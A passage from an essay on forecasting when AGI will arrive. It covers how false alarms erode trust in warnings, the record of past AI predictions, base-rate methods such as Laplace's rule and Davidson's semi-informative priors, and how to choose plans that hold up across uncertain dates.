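In Roulston and Smith's model, listeners respond to the forecaster's general warning policy rather than to each alarm. Roulston and Smith also varied how strongly compliance falls as the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01 and listeners who are mildly intolerant of false alarms, their formula implies that about 40% of people obey if the forecaster warns at a 1% probability and about 79% if the forecaster waits for 30%. The best threshold in that case is about 30%, which cuts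 expected costs by more than half compared with warning at 1%. When confident forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant, however, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because such listeners respond only to near-certainty, which the forecaster can hardly ever offer. Forecasters of AGI may well be in that position.

Failing to warn people can also damage their trust. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated a thousand years of floods in a community whose trust rises after correct warnings and falls after both false alarms and missed floods. Even when protective action cost nothing, the forecasters did best by not warning on weak evidence, because each false alarm made people less prepared for a later flood. In one run, a string of false alarms over ten years made a severe flood twelve years later more damaging, even though the forecasters predicted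 it correctly. Trust mattered most in communities that rarely flood, where forecasters have few chances to earn it back. Sawada and colleagues chose the rules for how trust changes, so the simulation shows what would happen if people behaved that way.

Better information would ease the conflict between warning early and keeping trust. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses game theory to model an authority and the people it may order to leave. The best remedy in the model is better detection, because the authority then has no reason to order an evacuation on weak evidence. Giving the authority more to lose by issuing an order can have the same effect. Grace's scored track records would work in this second way, because warning too readily would worsen a forecaster's score.

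### How people respond to false weather warnings

Tornado warnings are a good place to look for how quickly false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings, because so many are false. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) estimated that 74% of US tornado warnings over five years were false. Sheltering also takes time. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion annually.

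Some evidence suggests that false alarms lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different shares of false warnings. With other factors held constant, areas where that share was one standard deviation higher had 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter, so they had to infer that false alarms had made people ignore warnings.

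Trainor and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by telephoning people within a month of a tornado warning and asking what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how many false alarms its residents thought they had experienced. If residents had not noticed the difference, it probably did not teach them to distrust warnings, and the county rate may partly reflect other differences between counties.

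According to its abstract, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict protective action. People who believed that more warnings were false were more likely to take shelter. By contrast, in a survey of 640 undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which Sawada and colleagues summarize, the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each 1% rise in the share of warnings that students believed to be false. Older studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, which Trainor and colleagues review, mostly found no effect.

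Researchers can control how many false alarms people hear in an experiment, but not in a survey. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. The experiment had 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. More false alarms moderately reduced trust and compliance. Sawada and colleagues describe the effect as too small to suggest that reducing false alarms would significantly improve compliance. Both accounts can be right, because an effect can be large enough to detect but too small to justify missing more storms.

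Forecasters have nevertheless acted on the worry about false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American tornado forecasters now use a higher threshold for issuing warnings, accepting more missed storms in return for fewer false alarms. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms. But his earlier estimates with Sutter suggest little net gain, because the lives saved by fewer false alarms would roughly equal those lost through poorer detection.

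Trust in alarms has clearly collapsed in some places. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm has sounded falsely several times. Each time, the mayor has driven to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". Teaching people about alerts may help to prevent this. In a survey for *VigiFlood* (2020), a game about flood alerts, 17.65% of respondents said before playing that a false alert made them less vigilant, and fewer said so afterwards. The share who intended to always be vigilant rose from 58.82% to 67.65%. These percentages fit a sample of 34 people, in which the rise would be three players.

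None of these studies measures the loss of trust per alarm, so we can't use them to choose a row of the table. But they make a permanent 10% loss per false alarm implausible for tornadoes. With that loss, someone who heard three false warnings a year would have less than a 1% chance of responding after fifteen years, and many people in tornado country still take shelter. Either each false alarm reduces trust by much less than 10%, or people regain trust between alarms.

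AGI forecasters have fewer ways than tornado forecasters to regain trust after false alarms. Tornadoes strike every year and remind people why the warnings exist, while AGI has not yet arrived. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, they may count that warning as false too. But a forecaster who names a new year every three years needs thirty years to raise ten false alarms. This slow pace helps preserve trust only if the public judges each forecaster separately. If people lump together everyone who worries about AI, ten forecasters who name the same wrong year can raise ten false alarms at once.

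People may also stop heeding a warning before anyone knows whether it was false. Black and Ashley (2011) cite research in which tornado warnings saved the most lives when they came 10–15 minutes ahead. Longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning, possibly because people saw no tornado, decided the alarm was false and left shelter. A ministry that rushes in safeguards for 2028 could make the same mistake by dismantling them in 2030, when the hypothetical forecaster would still think the milestone was more likely than not to arrive.

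## The case for discounting early dates in the light of past predictions

Anyone who plans for an early quantile, or warns the public about one, relies on the forecaster's probabilities being roughly right. Sceptics argue that forecasts of human-level AI have been consistently too early since the 1950s. If that reflects an optimistic bias, forecasters or their readers should move the whole distribution later before anyone weighs the consequences of error. How far to move it depends on how inaccurate past forecasts were, and their record is less clear-cut than the most quoted predictions suggest.

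### What the pioneers predicted

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this from Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which implies a deadline of 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960, which implies a deadline of 1980. He adds that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so Simon was not predicting the end of human jobs. His prediction about machines' technical abilities was clear, though, and it had not come true by either date.

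Marvin Minsky may never have made his best-known prediction. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported that Minsky expected a machine as generally intelligent as the average person in three to eight years. Within a few months of starting to educate itself, the machine would be "at genius level". Colleagues Darrach consulted thought this somewhat wishful, and many suggested 15 years instead. Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and later called it "made up". Darrach was also careless elsewhere in the article, where he misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

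Better-attested predictions from those years also gave dates that were too early. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

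Other researchers of the time were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. About three in five therefore expected it by 2022.

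The optimism also faded sooner than people often assume. Muehlhauser places its peak between 1956 and 1973. People who later collected AI predictions found only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The investment boom of the 1980s was mainly in expert systems, which did narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another against promising too much. A few prominent people were badly wrong in one short period, which is weaker support for routinely discounting early dates than sixty years of repeated promises would be.

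### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for a pattern in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor assigned a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a predictor gave a date only for a weaker or a superintelligent form of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

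Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years, but about twenty years away was a common answer. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) expected AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) from journalists, writers and other non-experts. Expertise seems to have made little difference, since at the experts' rate, 11 of the non-expert predictions would have fallen in that range instead of 13. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had given waits similar to the rest.

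Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected a popular explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law", which says that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Others suspect that researchers choose dates about twenty years away because that is near enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to hold them to the prediction. The clustering fits this explanation, but Armstrong and Sotala call it only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

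Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to forecast AI badly, because people develop good judgement on tasks that they repeat and whose results they soon learn, while someone who forecasts AGI makes a long-range guess and may retire before the predicted date. With Ó hÉigeartaigh, they later examined five famous predictions about AI in detail and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

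In light of these results, Armstrong and Sotala recommend "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" rather than moving dates later. If the invented forecaster kept the median of 2035 but raised the spread σ from 1.17 to 1.5, the 10% date would become earlier, moving from the end of 2028 to the spring of that year.

The failures are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Until AGI arrives, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. Every date that has passed therefore counts as too early, and this would be true even if most forecasters tended to predict dates that were too late. If the yearly chance of AGI had always been 3.4%, each generation of researchers would have been right to put the median 20 years away. There would still have been a one in eight chance that three generations in a row saw their median date pass without AGI.

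The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a later version of the collection and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People with friends in machine learning might have collected forecasts with quite different dates.

### From overruns to a correction

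Psychologists have a better-tested reason to expect dates to be too early. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in 1994 by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students' average prediction was 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

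The usual explanation is that people picture the steps of their plan and leave out illness, broken equipment and other individually unlikely delays. But the fallacy concerns people's own projects. Armstrong and Sotala, citing the same experiments, note that managers often estimate a project's length quite well when they are not directly involved. The head of an AI company who predicts when the company will build AGI is in the same position as the students, unlike a superforecaster watching from outside.

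Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the remedy into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner sets aside the plan for the project at hand and looks at what happened to similar ones. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a British rail scheme whose promoters expected a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. Correcting the estimate takes four steps:

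1. Choose the class. Flyvbjerg, the consultancy Cowi and experts at the UK Department for Transport had put together 46 comparable rail projects.
2. Find the distribution of overruns. The rail figures in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) imply that half of such projects ran more than 40% over their forecast cost and a fifth ran more than 57% over.
3. Place the case. Without strong evidence that this scheme is better managed than its peers, treat it as a typical member of the class.
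4. Adjust. For an even chance of staying within budget, add 40% to the base cost, which gives £357 million. For an 80% chance, add 57%, which gives £400 million.

The choice between the last two figures, like the choice of a planning date, depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If a pound of overrun is four times as bad for a sponsor as a pound set aside needlessly, the sponsor should budget £400 million.

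A sceptic might apply the same steps to AI, using dated predictions as the class and the ratio of actual to predicted wait as the overrun. For Simon's chess prediction the ratio is 40/10, or 4. For his claim about "any work" the predicted wait was 20 years and the actual one is at least 66, so the ratio is at least 3.3. Multiplying the invented forecaster's nine-year median wait by 3.3 would move the median date from 2035 to 2056. The second step is the problem, because Flyvbjerg's class consists of finished projects with known costs, whereas nobody knows the actual wait for AGI, and people remember Simon's claim about "any work" largely because it failed.

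### A base rate for AGI

Laplace's rule of succession needs no finished cases. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, suppose that each year brings the same unknown chance p of success, and that before research began every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. A run of n failed years has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it counts against high values of p. The chance of k further failures is then

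∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Historians usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 failed years by the end of 2026. The chance of failing again in 2027 is 71/72, so the chance of success that year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance of ten more failures is 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is about 12%. The chance of success reaches one half after another 71 years, at the end of 2097.

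In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) did this calculation with 64 failed years and got a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He then explained why that was too high. If every value of p was equally likely in 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Those odds are implausible given how long ambitious research takes. They also depend on the unit of time, since counting in months instead of years raises the chance for the first decade to 99%.

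Davidson's remedy was to start from a much lower chance of success in the first year, 1/N, and to update it in the same way. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of k more failures is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1).

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice was N = 300. After 70 failures, that gives a probability of 1/370 for the next year and about 2.6% for the next ten years.

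He chose N by looking at four reference classes. One covers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another covers inventions that transformed work and society. From the four classes he settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for N, though he considered all the arguments for it fairly weak.

If the yearly chance of building AGI starts at 1/300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1/370. The low probability therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that such a project takes centuries, rather than from the failures. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. To justify a very low probability, a sceptic has to argue that AGI looked extremely hard from the start.

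Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, because a year of research now involves far more people and machines than a year in 1960. Davidson repeated the calculation with percentage increases in the total work done by researchers, and then in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Each increase counts as one trial. His chances of AGI by the end of 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
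|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He gave each of the three kinds of trial an initial weight of 30%, gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, and updated these weights on the failures so far. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18% by 2036.

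### How much the failed years count

The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. Under Laplace's rule, Davidson's 20% falls to 7% if one starts counting in 1800 and rises to 43% if one starts in 2000, when by his reckoning researchers could first afford as much computing power as a brain uses. Rail planners can consult dozens of similar projects, but AGI has no comparable set, and someone who chose "skills that AI systems have recently acquired" as the class would get much earlier dates. To address this, Davidson combines several classes and starts from a realistic first-year chance, which makes the starting year matter much less. The chance of AGI by 2036 is at most 28% in every version in his table. However, that range depends on the classes he picked, and he set their weights by intuition.

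A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a plain-language guide to Davidson's report, called the whole method "useless". The reader objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" at building AGI was, or why its chance of success should have anything to do with that of later trials. Davidson had already argued that the trials need not be real. In his view, they are a convenient way to produce a distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and readers can judge that distribution directly.

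Another objection is that the failure to build AGI when computing power was scarce is weak evidence about years when it is plentiful. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. According to a comparison that Muehlhauser cites, a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. If AGI needs more computing power than anyone had until recently, the early failures were certain and are no evidence about the chance of success now.

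Counting increases in computing power instead of years partly answers this objection, and it raises Davidson's central estimate from 4% to 15%. But his method spreads probability fairly evenly over the trials, so it cannot represent a belief that the next few increases matter far more than all the earlier ones. It also leaves out how capable AI systems already are. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. AI has advanced so much since then that it now probably makes them too low. He intended his figures as a starting point to be adjusted for such evidence, so a sceptic who quotes 8% as a finished forecast for 2036 is misusing them.

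Recent revisions to forecasts don't fit a permanent bias toward early dates either. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates over the past five years. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between two rounds a year apart. If the new dates are right, the old ones were too late. The revisions don't show that the new dates are right, and a shared mood could shift every method at once, but since 2021 forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI's scores on tests.

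Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project publishes some of the earliest dates, complained about the vocabulary of such corrections in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Taking the "outside view" originally meant ignoring the details of a case and relying on the statistics of a reference class of similar cases. He found people using the phrase for extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys, averaging several methods, and dismissing whatever sounded like science fiction. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, yet people gave all these methods the credit that reference-class forecasting had earned.

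Kokotajlo's complaint applies to many attempts to discount early dates. Someone who says "AI researchers are biased toward early dates, so I'll double the wait" has chosen the factor by intuition and not looked for biases in the other direction. Flyvbjerg's 40%, by contrast, is based on recorded overruns. A critical reviewer of the essay replied that "outside view" still has a useful meaning, and that listeners should ask which method a speaker means instead of banning the phrase. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by the ban. Under either rule, a sceptic would have to name the past cases and show how far off the predictions were.

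### Mixing a model with a base rate

A forecaster who fully trusts neither a model nor a base rate can mix them. Let M(t) be the model's probability that AGI arrives within t years, and B(t) the probability from the base rate. With weight w on the model, the mixed forecast is

F(t) = w × M(t) + (1 − w) × B(t).

Suppose that the invented forecaster's milestone is AGI and that the familiar curve, with its median of 2035, comes from a model. Laplace's rule can supply the base rate. It is more generous to early arrival than Davidson's preferred version with calendar years, so these figures understate how far a determined sceptic would move the dates:

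| Weight on the model | Chance by the end of 2036 | 10% date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | end of 2028 | end of 2035 |
| 75% | 43% | spring 2029 | autumn 2039 |
| 50% | 33% | autumn 2029 | spring 2048 |
| 25% | 23% | end of 2030 | end of 2067 |
| 0% | 12% | late 2034 | end of 2097 |

The forecaster has to combine probabilities rather than dates. The average of the two medians, 2035 and 2097, is 2066, but an equal mixture of the two distributions has a median of 2048 because the model places most of its probability in the next twenty years.

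Going from full trust in the model to an equal mixture delays the median by more than twelve years but the 10% date by only about ten months. The discount, like a chance of "never", therefore matters far more to a company that plans around the median than to a ministry with nine-to-one costs, which plans around the 10% date. Even with a quarter of the weight on the model, the ministry should be ready by the end of 2030.

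The formula does not set the starting weight. Kokotajlo objects to forecasters who combine methods with weights chosen by intuition, and he denies that research on forecasting tournaments supports the practice. A modeller who has already lengthened the tail because earlier predictions failed would also make the same correction twice by mixing in a base rate.

Once the forecaster has picked a weight, Bayes' rule determines how much later years without AGI should change it. Suppose the model and Laplace's rule have equal weights at the end of 2026, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2035. The probability of that outcome was 50% under the model and 71/80, or about 89%, under Laplace's rule. The weight on the model therefore falls to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.89), or about 36%. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2046, the weight falls to about 24%.

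## The case for not resting decisions on a date

Someone who discounts an early forecast still has a forecast, which depends on the chosen weights and reference class. Some writers think nobody can justify such forecasts well enough to base public policy on them. Others accept the forecasts but want plans that would work across a wide range of dates.

### Probabilities without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a democratic government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly because a forecaster put the chance of extinction at 10%, it must be able to explain to those companies where the 10%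 came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that.

An inductive estimate extrapolates from past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. A different dataset might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for insurance. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

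A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how the event would happen. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI needs by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct figure would not show whether people could control the result.

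That leaves subjective judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A good record of forecasting elections would not show whom to believe, because the skill may not carry over to AI and ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who overstate very small probabilities.

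Some decisions are clear despite this wide spread. Under the cost–loss rule, a measure that would fully prevent a disaster is worth buying at both groups' medians if it costs less than 0.38% of the loss, and at neither if it costs more than 3%. The disagreement matters only for measures in between. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. But they would not accept the two medians as limits, because both groups may share a bias. They also warn that if the loss includes everyone who might ever live, almost any measure costs less than 0.38% of it and is therefore worth buying under the rule.

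Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only partly to arrival dates. They think forecasting AI milestones is more achievable, since forecasters can build up a record on them, and they see a place for such forecasts in policy, but they object to how the milestones are defined. They agreed with Metaculus's 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. However, the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they think exam scores can't even be used to predict whether AI will replace workers. A labour ministry could therefore have a reliable date for that milestone and still not know when to have its retraining scheme ready.

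### Planning for every credible date

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

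Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that almost none of the others has better judgment. Second, many of these people are very unsure themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. By these estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong.

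Officials can also treat uncertainty as a reason not to act. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because experts also find it credible that it won't. Waiting for uncertainty about AI timelines to clear is no better, because Ord, like Yudkowsky, doubts that it will clear in time.

Like the writers who favor planning for early arrival, Ord advises hedging against it. But he thinks people already working on AI safety may have taken this too far and may undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results. He once thought it was too late to write another book on AI safety, because a book needs about five years to have much effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book would keep 80% of its value. The best option is often several times as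 good as the second best, in which case it would still be the best after losing 20% of its value. For options that take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that the best one would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival.

The 80% applies only to benefits that arrive in year five. Ord's median is about twelve years away, so benefits that arrive in 2038 keep half their value. A new research field or movement may do most of its good that late. Ord also grants that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing too late. By his argument, many slow projects shouldn't be rejected automatically, but each still has to be much better than the fast alternative.

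The late arrival of AI would also change what is worth doing today. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, the leading AI companies may be different, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, and would avoid statements that will discredit the speaker if AI takes longer.

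### Plans that survive a revised forecast

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that people have known for years that the danger is too great and too close, and that most new forecasts should not change what they do. A plan that changes with every small forecast revision was probably too fragile. Brundage (2022) had already argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that better forecasts would help less than people expect, partly because research had largely done the useful job of showing that AGI this century is a serious possibility.

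Elmore has seen people give up projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, as if work counted only if it was finished by then. They ignored both the good a project does along the way and the 50% chance that the forecast event comes later.

Her example of a robust plan is an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, which she says works even if progress is faster than expected. The plan is harder to defend if dangerous AI is decades away, because a pause now would delay AI's benefits for many years before it prevented any harm. A commenter also raised Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of agreement when it matters most. Elmore replied that trying to time the campaign is too clever, and that support will grow as people have longer to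 get used to the idea. Another commenter quoted a claim that US presidents who succeed in Congress gain influence for later votes. That would favour winning a pause early, but it doesn't show what happens if an early campaign fails.

Writing in thezvi in November 2026, Mowshowitz calls a plan bad if it needs more time than it would have should superintelligence arrive in 2027, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. This test doesn't require a median date, but it does depend on a forecast that superintelligence could arrive in 2027, since nobody would reject a plan for failing in a year when arrival was impossible. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time.

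### A fast plan, a slow plan and a mixed one

Suppose a foundation with a fixed sum for AI safety uses the hypothetical forecaster's curve. The curve gives a 25% chance of "early" arrival (by early 2031), a 50% chance of "middle" arrival (between then and late 2046), and a 25% chance of "late" arrival (after that).

The fast plan pays for safeguards that use existing techniques and will gradually go out of date. The slow plan trains researchers and founds institutions that achieve nothing before 2031. The mixed plan gives half the money to each. Suppose that half the money buys 70% of the benefit, because the foundation pays for the best projects first. In invented units, the benefits are:

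| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Slow | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The mixed plan wins easily. To see how far the forecast would have to move to change that, let e be the chance of early arrival and keep middle arrival twice as likely as late. The fast plan's expected benefit is then

10e + 4 × ⅔(1 − e) = 2.67 + 7.33e,

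and the slow plan's is

(6 × ⅔ + 10 × ⅓)(1 − e) = 7.33(1 − e).

The fast plan is better than the mixed one when e, the chance of early arrival, is above about 59%, and the slow plan is better than the mixed one when e is below about 5%. If e rises from 25% to 40%, it is still between those thresholds, so the foundation should change nothing, as Elmore would advise.

Her advice is less safe if half the money buys only half the benefit. The mixed plan is then worth 5 no matter when AI arrives. That is the average value of the other two plans, so it can never beat both. The choice is then between fast and slow, and it reverses when e passes about 32%, so a rise from 25% to 35% would be enough to change it. People choosing a career are often in this position, because a half-finished doctorate is worth much less than half of a finished one.

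Large forecast revisions can reverse the choice of plan even when splitting the money is worthwhile. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A median of 2030 implies a probability of a little over 50% by early 2031, which still favours the mixed plan. With a median of 2027, the probability is probably well above 59%, which favours the fast plan. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their new dates, so a foundation that had stopped following forecasts in the spring would have missed the change.

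The fast plan fails Mowshowitz's test because it has no fallback, and the slow plan fails because it needs too much time, so only the mixed plan passes. But if the chances were 70%, 20% and 10%, the fast plan would have an expected benefit of 7.8, and a foundation that applied the test strictly would reject the better bet. The test suits people who could not accept a result of zero.

### Choices that turn on the date

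A new forecast is useful for a decision only if it could change which option is best. David Manheim, commenting on Elmore's essay, gave an example where it could not. If mass unemployment is coming, he wrote, people need the same policies whether it is five years away or seven.

Another commenter, tlevin, agreed that people plan too much around a median, but listed choices for which better forecasts would be "incredibly useful":

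- Campaigners need to know whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI.
- People who speak publicly need to know whether decision-makers will still remember what they said in 2025.
- Students have to decide whether to train for several years or start work now.
- Philanthropists have to decide when to spend their money.
- Safety researchers need to know whether the most transformative systems will resemble today's, since that determines how useful current technical research will be.

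In the newsletter Multiplier, tlevin later worked through the student's choice. In the example, a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027 makes a graduate 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and work after that doesn't count, the student produces 7 units of work either way, from five years at 1.4 with the degree or seven years at 1 without it.

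The newsletter then replaces the single deadline with important decisions spread over time, because some will come before AI reaches the milestone and others after it. About 15% of their total importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. The degree makes no difference after 2036, so the comparison leaves out the last 40%. The degree then scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, and starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. If work before 2029 counts three times as much because fewer people are doing it, starting immediately scores 90, compared with 63 for the degree.

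The factor of three is a guess that tlevin admits may be totally wrong, but it could be much smaller without changing the answer. The degree adds 0.4 × 45 = 18 points after 2028 and gives up 15 points before then, so starting immediately is better if early work counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work. In this example, the student would learn more from a better estimate of that factor than from a slightly better date.

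People who agree on AI timelines may still have good reason to plan for different ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Outreach to students, or support for politicians seeking junior office, is worth much more in the two later worlds. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, the note favours focusing on timelines of two to ten years, the shorter ones for researchers who can start now and the longer ones for funders, because money is hard to spend well quickly.

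In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs similar arguments and suggests that the AI safety community focus on roughly the 30th percentile of its forecast. One reason is that people can move from short-term to long-term work if AI takes longer, but community building can't be rushed at the end. For the invented forecaster, the 30th percentile is late 2031. Under the planning rule for unequal costs, choosing that date implies that a year of being unprepared is 7/3 times as bad as a year of being ready too soon. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and would ideally weigh every date by its probability.

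### Whether refusing to forecast hides a forecast

Choosing a plan without naming a date still implies a belief about dates. If the foundation accepts the benefits in the table and chooses the mixed plan, it is acting as though the chance of early arrival is between about 5% and 59%. That range is much vaguer than a median forecast and much easier to defend. Choosing the slow plan implies a stronger belief, that early arrival is less than 5% likely, and the foundation would have to justify that belief even if it declined to make a forecast.

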